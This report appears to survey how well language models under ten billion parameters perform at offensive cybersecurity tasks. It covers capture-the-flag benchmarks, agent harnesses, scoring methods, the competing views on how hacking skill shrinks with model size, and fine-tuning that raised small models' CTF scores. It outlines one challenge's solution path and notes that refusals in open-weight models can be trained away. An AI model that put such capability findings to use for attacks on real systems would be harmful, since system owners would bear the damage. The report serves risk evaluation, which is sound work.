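# How well language models under ten billion parameters perform at offensive cybersecurity

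## Small models, hacking tasks and how they are scored

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating with numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The largest open models have more than a trillion parameters and need server hardware. Small models, meaning those with fewer than ten billion parameters in total, run on a laptop and sometimes on a phone. Offensive cybersecurity is the practice of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Criminals do this, and companies also pay testers to break into their networks so they can find weaknesses before attackers do.

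Nobody supervises a language model running on a private laptop or phone, so it matters how much hacking ability a model loses when a developer shrinks it to fit on one. OpenAI concedes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once it releases a model's parameters, determined attackers could train away the refusals, and it could not revoke their access. For some years, attackers still needed powerful hardware, because only very large models could carry out an attack of several steps. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, argue that capable small models are now removing this obstacle. How far they have removed it depends partly on how model size is counted, since developers publish more than one number for it.

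### Total, active and effective parameters

An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to produce every token, so its parameter count indicates both how much memory it needs and how much arithmetic it performs. In two other common designs, a single count does not indicate both.

The first is the mixture of experts. Most of the model's parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and the router picks four per layer, so only 3.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters are active for each token. The idle experts still have to stay in memory because the router may pick them for the next token. OpenAI fits the model on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory by storing the experts at about four bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, a technique called quantization.

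The "E" in Google's Gemma 4 E4B stands for "effective". Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 4.5 billion effective parameters out of 8 billion in total. Most of the difference comes from lookup tables with 2.8 billion parameters, which give each layer its own small entry for every token in the vocabulary. Google leaves these tables out of the effective count because looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, but they still take up storage. The two counts are easy to mix up. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), for example, gives E4B's total as about 4 billion, half of Google's figure.

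The Gemma family suggests that total parameters are a better measure of whether a model is small than active parameters. It includes a mixture of experts with 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. Google DeepMind reports that this model scores far higher than E4B, although its active parameter count alone would predict slightly lower scores. It gets 82.3 percent against 58.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 77.1 against 52.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models also differ in ways other than size, but the parameters that are inactive for any one token evidently contribute a great deal. Since the gap is as wide in programming as in science, they probably do more than store facts. They also take up memory. Google estimates that, at four bits per parameter, the mixture of experts needs 14.4 gigabytes and E4B needs 4.5.

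This report therefore classifies models by their total number of parameters. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion, is a small model, but gpt-oss-20b is not, although it runs on a good laptop. Its results are reported as those of a larger model with few active parameters. The ten-billion cutoff is a convention and will become outdated. Nordio and Lotto point out that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, counted as large in 2019.

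Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, which shrinks the model without changing its parameter count. Google estimates that E4B needs 17.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 2.5 gigabytes in its phone version. Compressing a model after training can make it perform worse. Google trains special versions to withstand compression and says they perform almost identically to the originals, but a score from a full-precision copy on a server may not apply to the copy on a phone.

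### What counts as a hacking task

Two of the three kinds of task that researchers use to test hacking ability are finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. To test whether a model can find vulnerabilities, researchers give it source code, and it must determine whether the code contains a flaw. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies PrimeVul, which has 6,968 items, as a test that requires detecting flaws but not exploiting them, and that gives the model no live system to explore. Writing an exploit means producing code or a sequence of actions that makes use of a vulnerability, which the task may already have pointed out. This category includes privilege escalation, in which the model starts with an ordinary account on a test machine and tries to gain full administrator control.

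A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, usually calls for both skills in succession. The organizers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, file or server, and whoever recovers the string has solved the challenge. CTFs began as a sport and a teaching tool for people. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, sort them into six categories:

- cryptography, where the solver recovers an encrypted message;
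- forensics, where the flag lies in damaged files or recorded network traffic;
- binary exploitation ("pwn"), where the solver makes a running program misbehave;
- reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code;
- web, where the target is a site with a flaw in it;
- miscellaneous.

The categories require quite different knowledge. A cryptography challenge may need number theory and almost no familiarity with operating systems, so a single CTF score averages over skills even though a model could be much better at some than others.

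### Agents and harnesses

A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The model and harness running in a loop make up an agent. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides each turn of the loop into three steps. The model reads its memory and writes a response containing a command, the harness runs the command, and the harness adds the output to the memory. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

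In one of their challenges, MOTP, the target is a practice website whose login page asks for one-time codes as well as a password. The agent receives the site's address and a copy of its files, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. A successful run goes roughly as follows. The agent lists the files, opens the code for the login page, and finds a username and password that the developer left there. It then reads the code that checks the one-time codes and notices that it compares values too loosely. The agent sends a login request that passes the loose check, receives a page with the real flag, and submits that flag.

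The official score for each challenge is 1 or 0. Because so many agents got partway and scored 0, Zhang and colleagues also broke the challenges into questions, each with its own answer. In one run on MOTP guided by these questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly. Its one mistake was to name the wrong file as the location of the faulty check, but it still captured the flag.

The harness has a large effect on the score. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4o with a simple harness that allowed ten commands, showed the model only its last five exchanges and cut each output to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 school-level challenges, and 43 when given ten attempts at each. They then gave the agent its full history, longer outputs, more tools, 30 turns and instructions to reason before each command. They also had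 a second, stronger model write a plan partway through, and allowed five attempts. The agent then solved 81 challenges. It still solved 79 when GPT-4o wrote the plans itself, so the stronger planner accounts for little of the gain.

A low score can therefore reflect a poor harness as much as a weak model, and comparing a small model with a large one means little unless both used the same harness. Zhuo and colleagues give every model in their tests the same harness and at most 40 turns.

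### A ladder of benchmarks

Research on small models often uses the same three public collections of CTF challenges, which can be roughly ordered by difficulty. The counts below come from Zhuo and colleagues, who repaired what they could but could not get 17 challenges across the three collections to run.

| Benchmark | Level | Usable tasks | Binary exploitation tasks | Value of one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
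| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 38 | 0.5 points |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2 | 2.5 points |

InterCode-CTF is the oldest of these benchmarks. *InterCode* (Yang et al., 2023) introduced it with 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for school students. Each challenge consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, in an isolated container where the agent can do no damage. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 challenges, mostly because they depended on web resources that were no longer available, and an earlier team at DeepMind kept only 81. Scores from different papers may therefore be based on different sets of challenges.

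For NYU CTF Bench, Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges from CSAW, a student competition run by New York University, and confirmed that 200 could still be solved. The qualifying rounds supplied 125 of these and the much harder finals 75. Cybench takes its 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rates difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This was a good guide to difficulty for models as well. Without hints, none of the eight models tested in 2024 solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

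School-level hacking challenges are still useful for testing small models, though not for large ones. OpenAI no longer reports results on them because they are too easy to indicate risk. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, solved nearly half of the school-level set InterCode-CTF but under 1 percent of NYU CTF Bench, before any special training. At that level of ability, only InterCode-CTF leaves much room to see differences between models. However, just two of its 91 tasks involve binary exploitation and two involve the web, so a good result is weak evidence that a model can attack running software.

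### Why a security quiz is a different test

Multiple-choice quizzes are cheaper to run than these hacking tasks, and some cover computer security, including part of WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge. In a quiz, the model has to recognize the correct statement among a few candidates. The agent in the MOTP example had to decide which file to open, interpret what came back and produce a request that a real server would accept, all without a list of answers to choose from. It could also recover from mistakes, since a failed command returns an error message and the agent can try something else. A quiz doesn't allow such retries, so it can't measure how well a model uses them.

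Shao and colleagues similarly argue that CTFs test procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Zhuo and colleagues add that quiz results change with the formatting of the question and have little to do with real operations. Quizzes are still a reasonable measure of what a model has memorized, which is different from what it can do at a terminal.

### Pass@k and share retained

Agents are erratic, and the same model may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore report Pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the score for a single attempt. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

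1 − (1 − p)^k

and Pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. A task with p = 0.2 contributes 0.2 to Pass@1 and 0.67 to Pass@5.

Large values of k can make a model look more reliable than it is. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports Pass@12. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, 12 runs drawn at random will include it three times out of four, so the challenge scores 0.75 even though the model fails it about 94 percent of the time. Pass@12 is still a fairly good measure for an attacker who has a copy of the target program and can let a small model try all night for the price of the electricity. Pass@1 is more realistic for attacks on a live system, where failed attempts may alert the defenders.

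Nordio and Lotto found that Gemma 4 E4B solved 25 percent of tasks with one attempt at each and 41 percent with five. If it had had the same one-in-four chance on every task, five attempts would have raised the figure to 76 percent. The shortfall means that the model solves some tasks fairly reliably but almost never solves many of the others.

To say how much ability survives shrinking, one also needs a way to compare two models. The share retained is a small model's score above chance divided by a larger model's score above chance on the same test:

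share retained = (small model's score − chance) / (larger model's score − chance)

In a hypothetical quiz with four options per question, random guessing earns 25 percent on average. If a larger model scores 85 percent and a small one 55, dividing 55 by 85 suggests that the small model has 65 percent of the larger one's ability. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores first gives 30/60, or 50 percent. Without this correction, small models would look better on quizzes than on CTFs simply because quiz answers can be guessed from a short list of options and CTF flags can't.

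On CTFs, the score expected from guessing is close to zero, but not exactly zero. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got 9 of the 85 right. They judged seven of these to be easy, but also suspected that some of the challenges had been in the training data. The ratio is also imperfect because it depends on which larger model is chosen. If that model scores near 100 percent, the test understates its advantage, and the small model seems to retain more of the larger model's ability than it does.

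Small test sets make all of these numbers imprecise. Cybench has 40 tasks, so each flag adds 2.5 percentage points to a model's score. If a larger model solves eight tasks and a small one solves two, the small model retains 25 percent of the larger model's score, and one more flag would raise that to 37.5 percent. If the 40 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a model that solves four of them could have a true success rate from about 3 to 24 percent. Scores also vary when the same model repeats the same tasks. Nordio and Lotto ran Gemma 4 E2B, the smaller sibling of E4B, five times with the same settings on school-level challenges, and its results ranged from 12 to 17 percent. A lead of one or two flags on Cybench is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

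## Three views on what small models keep

There are three main explanations for why a small model might keep, say, a quarter of a larger model's hacking score. The procedure view is that hacking mostly consists of trying things on a machine and reading the results. That takes little memorized knowledge, so a model should lose little of the ability when a developer shrinks it. The size view is that real attacks require long plans, recovery from errors and wide background knowledge, all of which fade as models get smaller. The training view is that small models have little general ability, but developers can train narrow skills into them or make up for their weaknesses with a good harness. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and several researchers have given arguments for more than one.

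### What each step of an attack needs

An attack is a series of steps, and a model may need up to four things to take one of them:

- a remembered fact, which it learned in training and can't find on the target;
- a fact read from the target, such as a file name or a software version;
- a reasoning step, which connects these facts to something worth trying;
- a correctly formed action, meaning a command or request that the target will accept.

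The MOTP challenge requires all four. The model reads the leftover password and the login check's code from the target. It has to recall how the site's programming language compares values of different types, because the files don't explain this. It then reasons about what would pass the loose check and acts by sending the login request.

An agent that doesn't remember a program's options can often read them on the program's help page, so the line between remembered facts and facts read from the target can shift. Some of what a model remembers is also procedure rather than fact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable instructions for agents, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between declarative memory, which holds facts, and procedural memory, which holds rules about what to do in a given situation. On this account, experts differ from novices mainly in how many such rules they have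 available.

A language model has to store the rules for hacking in its parameters, just as it stores facts, so hacking could be entirely procedural and still need a lot of memory. The procedure view therefore also depends on the rules being common knowledge. Tutorials often repeat the standard techniques, whereas a rare fact may appear in only a few documents.

### The procedure view

Much of what an attacker needs to know is specific to the target: which programs it runs, who has an account, where someone left a password. No model could have memorized these details, so a large model has to look them up just as a small one does. The attacker can also check most steps by running them. Finally, training data contains a lot of code and command-line text, so even a small model has seen correctly formed commands many times.

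*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for the importance of checking. Written instructions help agents a lot in some fields but hardly at all in hacking puzzles. The paper argues that this is because in hacking "the environment itself supplies the procedural correction signal" that the instructions would otherwise provide. It says feedback is useful when the same action always gives the same result, the result is structured, and it arrives soon enough for the agent to change course. Hacking puzzles meet all three conditions when the agent has good tools. The paper describes feedback in health care, where instructions help most, as weak, delayed or absent.

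This doesn't yet show that small models can do without instructions. Chacko and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, which may not have needed instructions because it had already learned the procedures in training. A small model might not have learned them and might be unable to work them out from error messages. The researchers also concede that their puzzles may have been too easy for the instructions to make much difference.

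Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist of AISLE, a security company that finds software flaws, also supports this view. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* responds to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills that was made available only to selected organizations. Fort writes that ability in this field "doesn't scale smoothly with model size" and argues that cheap models can do much of the analysis once other software has narrowed the search to the right piece of code. His claim is mainly about finding flaws, and he allows that writing exploits may depend more on the most advanced models. The smallest model he tested, gpt-oss-20b, is also above the ten-billion-parameter cutoff.

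If hacking needs few rare facts and dangerous biology needs many, shrinking a model should weaken its hacking less than its biology. This is a hypothesis assembled from several people's arguments. The biology half comes largely from work on filtering training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) treats the biological danger as stored knowledge, which developers can keep out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise describes removing documents as a highly effective way to suppress capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

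*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the comparison. It says that many harmful capabilities "come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning", and reports that web browsing helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in biology but not in hacking. But that model has far more than ten billion parameters, and the paper does not examine what happens when a model shrinks. The filtering argument is also incomplete, because removing every text about hacking from the training data might damage hacking ability just as badly. Success with biology alone therefore doesn't show that the two fields differ.

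### The size view

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of its steps right, another gets 95 percent right, and any mistake ruins the attack. They would succeed 95 and 77 percent of the time over five steps, but 82 and 36 percent of the time over 20. A test made of short tasks would therefore greatly understate the gap between the two models in a real attack.

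Supporters of the procedure view can reply that a mistake rarely ruins an attack, because the agent sees an error message and tries again. If the weaker model notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36 to 95 percent. The dispute is then about whether small models notice and recover from their errors.

Nordio and Lotto give reasons to doubt that they do. They say that as logs and failed commands pile up in a small model's input, the model strays from its instructions, invents command syntax and repeats failed attempts, long before the input reaches the model's maximum length. So feedback meant to help the agent can also overwhelm it. Zhuo and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models are better at reasoning over long inputs, composing commands and keeping track of what has happened. They conclude that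 model capacity "remains a strong predictor of success" even after fine-tuning.

A model's size may also affect how well it decides what to look up. A server can hold thousands of files, and an agent needs some idea of what a normal configuration looks like before it can notice an abnormal one. Being able to read a fact from the target is of little use to a model that doesn't recognize the fact's importance. Chacko and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they predict that instructions will still help when they contain something the environment can't supply, such as the conventions of a field.

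The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, argues that extra attempts can't make up for a lack of intelligence. His example is an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. To understand it, a model has to combine a missing check, a number that overflows, and a branch of code that runs when it never should. He says a weak model will never put these together, however long it runs.

In terms of Pass@k, antirez is claiming that the model's chance of success on a single attempt is zero. If the chance were 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time, but if it is zero, more attempts will not help. A chance of exactly zero is hard to prove, and Fort reports that one open model, gpt-oss-120b, did find the flaw, though it is not small by total parameters. antirez thinks weak models sometimes appear to succeed because they invent flaws and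 occasionally hit on a real one. Researchers can test for this by also showing a model the repaired code, since a model that understands the flaw should stop reporting it.

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes another objection to Fort's argument, that finding a vulnerability is not the same as writing an exploit for it. Fort accepts this distinction. He divides the work into scanning a large codebase, spotting the flaw, confirming it, repairing it and possibly exploiting it, and he expects model size to matter more for some of these stages than for others. A supporter of the size view would add that an attacker has to complete several stages in a row, so being good at one of them may not help much.

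### The training view

Zhuo and colleagues also argue for the training view. They agree that most open models are poor at long-range planning and at choosing tools, but consider the shortage of good training data a more serious problem. Competition organizers often take their targets offline soon after the event, which leaves few step-by-step records of attacks. Code is abundant, but it does not show an attacker exploring a system, failing and changing course. They also report that models trained as software engineers did badly at hacking, and infer that the skills don't transfer. If they are right, the abundance of code is weaker support for the procedure view than it seems.

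In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) conclude from their work on privilege escalation that "small local models can be adapted to complex security tasks". Like Chacko and colleagues, they rely on hacking results being easy to check automatically, but they use the checks during training. Their model first imitates successful examples, then goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model has gained administrator control.

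The imitation stage comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already sometimes produces. Normann and colleagues expect the method to suit other tasks whose outcome a program can check, and suggest giving each task its own small set of added parameters on top of a shared model. They also partly accept the size view. When their model struggled with a kind of weakness they had left out of its training, they suggested that it lacked the necessary knowledge from its original training.

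Cisco makes a similar case for a narrower job. Its Antares models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, take a description of a known type of weakness and look for the files most likely to contain it. Cisco concluded from earlier research that a model of modest size can search usefully if it has learned a good search strategy, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco's open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper*. The models search for patterns in the code, read files and backtrack when a lead fails. They only locate the files, and human experts and other tools still have to do the rest.

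A harness can supply some of what training doesn't. Nordio and Lotto run the same small model in two roles. One copy plans the attack and sees only short reports, while the other starts fresh for each plan it carries out, so neither has to read the whole history of commands and outputs. They see a "latent agentic potential" in small models, but add that the underlying model must be capable enough to solve the problem once the harness has divided it up. *SoK* suggests that written procedures could partly substitute for model size, although if Chacko and colleagues are right, the feedback in hacking already provides much of the guidance that such procedures would.

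Fort goes further and says that the advantage in AI security lies in the whole system, including the expertise built into it. He thinks many cheap models searching everywhere can find more flaws than one excellent model that has to guess where to look. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* extends the argument to specialist models, including some with only 4 billion parameters. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its record of finding flaws is also weak evidence about small models, because its system has used various kinds of models. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguished the company's "toy experiments with tiny models" from the performance of its full system.

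### Where the views part

The three views predict different results on at least five points. Most of these predictions follow from arguments whose proponents did not make the predictions themselves.

| Disputed point | Procedure view | Size view | Training view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking compared with biology | Small models retain clearly more of their hacking ability | They lose as much in hacking, or more, because attacks take many steps | They do badly in both until someone trains them |
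| Longer attacks | The gap to large models grows slowly, because agents can correct their errors | The gap grows quickly | The gap grows quickly unless the harness divides up the task or training covers it |
| More attempts | Small models largely catch up | They stop improving, because some tasks are beyond them | They catch up only on the kinds of task they trained on |
| Written instructions or web search | Little benefit, because the target already shows most of what the agent needs | Little benefit, because the model can't use them well | A clear benefit when they supply a missing procedure |
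| Training on one kind of weakness | Gains carry over to other kinds, because the routine of trying and checking is the same | Gains are small and mostly on easy tasks | Gains are large on that kind and small elsewhere |

If a small model that has not been fine-tuned scores badly in a simple harness, the result fits both the size view and the training view. A large gain after fine-tuning would count against the size view, but researchers would have to test the model on security weaknesses absent from its training to choose between the other two views.

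The procedure view is harder to test by comparing how well models find vulnerabilities with how well they exploit them, because its supporters' arguments lead to opposite predictions. If small models benefit mainly from being able to check their work, they should retain more skill at writing exploits, which either work or don't, than at judging source code without running it. Fort expects roughly the opposite, which the size view also implies, since a working exploit usually takes more steps than finding a flaw. If small models turn out to be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, ease of checking can't be the main reason they keep the skills they do.

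## Capture-the-flag scores by model size

Measuring how model size affects hacking ability requires keeping the harness fixed and changing only the model. Zhuo and colleagues did this with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on 9,464 simulated records of hacking attempts, and they call both the method and the fine-tuned models Cyber-Zero. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then fine-tuned the same three models on only 486 records, which came from challenges that were actually run.

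### How they made the training data

Competition players often publish writeups explaining how they solved a challenge. These remain available after the organizers take the challenge offline, so Cyber-Zero used 6,188 of them, covering 4,610 challenges, as raw material. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, acted out each challenge without running any commands on a real machine. One copy played a contestant who had seen the challenge but not the writeup. The other played the computer, using the writeup and the flag to invent plausible output for each command and give a hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept only records that ended with the right flag and passed further checks, and they excluded writeups from the competitions that supply the test challenges.

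CTF-Dojo rebuilt 658 old challenges as working systems, using an archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted the challenges, sometimes with a writeup as a hint. The models solved 274 challenges, producing 1,006 records of successful attempts. The researchers kept at most two records per challenge so that easy challenges wouldn't dominate, which left 486.

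In the CTF-Dojo records, "verified" means that a program confirmed the flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that nobody checked how the agent got it. A record in which the agent stumbled on an exposed flag would also count as a success.

Fine-tuning on successful solutions can make a small model worse if the solutions don't include recovering from errors. As a comparison, Cyber-Zero had a model write each training record in one pass instead of acting it out turn by turn, which produced shorter records with few errors. After training on them, Qwen3-8B's score on the school-level InterCode-CTF fell from 46.5 to 25.3 percent. It solved nothing on the two harder benchmarks and repeated itself far more.

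### The scores

The scores below are the percentages of tasks each model solved at Pass@1 in the same harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of early 2025, is included for comparison.

| Model | Extra training | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 55.0 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 60.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
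| Qwen3-8B | Cyber-Zero | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cyber-Zero | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | CTF-Dojo | 53.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | CTF-Dojo | 71.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 |

After Cyber-Zero training, the 8B model scored higher on all three benchmarks than the 32B model without extra training, so on these figures the training raised scores more than a fourfold increase in size did. On NYU CTF Bench, the 8B model solved 12 of the 192 tasks, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, which had generated its training data. The 32B model solved 26 after the same training. It could surpass DeepSeek-V3 because the simulated contestant in the training data received hints based on human writeups, so the 32B model could learn from solutions that DeepSeek-V3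 would not have found alone.

But the larger models gained at least as much from the same training. Across all 323 tasks, the 8B model's score rose from 14.2 to 23.2 percent and the 32B model's from 20.3 to 33.4 percent. The 8B model scored 70 percent as high as the 32B model before training and 69 percent as high after. These results fit the training view, because skills that had looked absent appeared after fine-tuning. They also fit the size view, because someone with the same data and a bigger model would still be ahead by about the same proportion.

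Cyber-Zero training made the models less likely to get stuck repeating an action. Zhuo and colleagues measured how often a model took the same action three times in a row, counting only runs that ended within the limits on turns and input length. Averaged over the benchmarks, this happened in 46 percent of the 8B model's runs and 17 percent of the 32B model's before training, and in 19 and 7 percent after. Smaller models repeated actions more often both before and after training, though the trained 8B model did so about as often as the untrained 32B model.

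Some of the low scores before training have little to do with hacking skill, because a model can also score zero if it doesn't know how to use the test harness. SWE-agent-LM-7B, an existing model fine-tuned for software engineering, solved no tasks, and its output showed that it was failing to follow basic instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, it solved 46.2 percent of InterCode-CTF, almost the same as an ordinary 7B model with that training.

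Training on a wider variety of challenges also raised scores. The 14B model scored 58.2 percent on InterCode-CTF after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, only about three points above its untrained score, and 73.6 percent after training on all of them. Extra attempts helped too, but the trained 8B and 14B models outscored the untrained versions at every number of attempts from one to five.

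### Difficulty or chance?

Before training, the 8B model's score was about 78 percent of the 32B model's on the school-level tasks but only 17 percent on the university-level ones. After Cyber-Zero training, the figures were 79 and 47 percent. One possible interpretation is that small models can do simple hacking but nothing harder, and that training gives them some of the missing ability.

The models solved too few tasks to support a conclusion that strong, and the apparent rise from 17 to 47 percent may be due to chance. The 17 percent figure compares one or two flags with nine. If the 192 tasks are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 95 percent. After training, the comparison is 12 flags with 26, and the range is roughly 24 to 89 percent, against 66 to 94 percent on InterCode-CTF. All three ranges overlap, though accounting for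 the fact that both models attempted the same tasks would probably narrow them a little.

More comparisons help somewhat. The two papers contain enough scores to calculate the share retained for six pairs of models.

| Pair | Extra training | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B against 32B | None | 78% | 17% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 8B against 32B | Cyber-Zero | 79% | 47% | 57% |
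| Qwen3, 8B against 32B | CTF-Dojo | 64% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B against 32B | None | 50% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B against 32B | Cyber-Zero | 66% | 42% | 50% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B against 32B | Cyber-Zero | 65% | 69% | 43% |

In five of the six pairs, the small model retained less on NYU CTF Bench than on InterCode-CTF. The pairs aren't independent, since they share test tasks and in some cases training data, but the direction of the difference is probably real. Its size is less certain. For the older Qwen2.5 models without extra training, the drop was from 50 to 43 percent, much smaller than the drop in the first row.

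Cybench adds almost no evidence about the effect of model size. The percentages in its column range from 0 to 100 because the models solved so few of its 40 tasks. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each solved two tasks, while Qwen3-14B solved five. After Cyber-Zero training, the 14B model solved eight and the 32B model solved seven. The 14B model is probably not better at hacking, since it trails the 32B model on both of the larger benchmarks.

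Even if the 8B model does retain a smaller share of the 32B model's score on harder tasks, those tasks may not require anything that small models lack. After Cyber-Zero training, the 32B model's odds of success (successes per failure) were about 2.5 times the 8B model's on InterCode-CTF and about 2.3 times on the harder NYU CTF Bench, so its advantage in odds was about the same on both. The share retained still fell from 79 to 47 percent because both models scored lower on the harder tasks, and a constant advantage in odds has a larger effect on the ratio of scores when scores are low. After CTF-Dojo training, the 32B model's odds were 4.3 times the 8B model's on the easier set and 2.7 times on the harder one, so its advantage shrank with difficulty, if anything.

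The advantage grows with difficulty only among the models without extra training, from 1.7 on the easier set to about 6 on the harder one, and the second number is again based on one or two flags. The size view predicts that the gap will grow quickly as attacks get longer. These scores support that prediction less than the raw percentages appear to, although difficulty is not quite the same as length.

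### Doubts about the baselines

The scores before training are the weakest part of the evidence. Zhuo and colleagues report two sets for Qwen3-32B. Their main table lists 60.0 percent on InterCode-CTF, 4.7 on NYU CTF Bench and 5.0 on Cybench, but their discussion of the results gives 69.7, 4.5 and 12.5. With the second set, the 8B model would retain 67 percent of the 32B model's InterCode-CTF score instead of 78 percent. The trained 8B model would also no longer beat the untrained 32B model on that benchmark, though it would still lead on NYU CTF Bench. Their cost comparison uses a third set of averages, which puts the 8B model at 13.3 percent overall instead of 14.2.

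Some of the baselines also don't match any whole number of tasks. A model that gets one attempt at each of 192 tasks can score 0.5 percent or 1.0 percent, but not 0.8 percent. Qwen3-8B's 46.5 percent and Qwen3-32B's 60.0 percent on the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks don't correspond to whole numbers either, whereas the scores after training all do. The researchers may have averaged several runs for some of the baselines. CTF-Dojo reports Qwen3 baselines that are identical to the decimal, but they probably come from the same runs, so they don't help explain the discrepancy.

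The two papers also label the older models differently. Both report scores of 34.1, 2.0 and 0.0 percent for a 7B model, but the Cyber-Zero paper calls it Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general-purpose model, while CTF-Dojo calls it Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained specially for programming. The labels for the 14B and 32B versions differ in the same way. The Coder label is more likely to be right, since the Cyber-Zero paper cites the Qwen2.5-Coder technical report when it introduces these models. The difference would matter to anyone using the scores to judge whether programming ability carries over to hacking.

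None of this casts much doubt on the main result that fine-tuning helped at every size. All nine Qwen3 scores rose with Cyber-Zero, and all nine rose with CTF-Dojo. But the share that a small model retains without special training is much less certain than a figure like 78 percent implies.

### CTF scores in developers' reports

Developers have occasionally published CTF results for their own small models. An early example is *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its second generation of open models. CodeGemma 7B, a first-generation model built for programming, solved 12 of 76 InterCode-CTF challenges (16 percent), while the newer and larger Gemma 2 27B solved 34 (45 percent). On Google's internal set of 13 challenges, CodeGemma 7B solved none and Gemma 2 27B solved one. Neither model solved any challenges in a third test based on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site.

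CodeGemma retained 35 percent of the larger Google model's score, a much smaller share than the Qwen models retained. But the two Google models belong to different generations, so the gap reflects general progress as well as size. The rise from CodeGemma's 16 percent to Qwen3-8B's 46.5 percent also cannot be attributed to better small models alone, because the harness affects scores too. Google used the testing method of an earlier DeepMind study, in which the top score on InterCode-CTF was 29 percent. Turtayev and colleagues later reached 95 percent, largely by improving the harness.

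Google's 2026 report on Gemma 4 gives no CTF scores. The nearest thing in it is Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests general command-line work and not hacking as such. Google DeepMind reports these results, shown here next to the LiveCodeBench programming scores:

| Model | Terminal-Bench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18 | 72 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 3.8 billion active | 14 | 77 |
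| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 29 |

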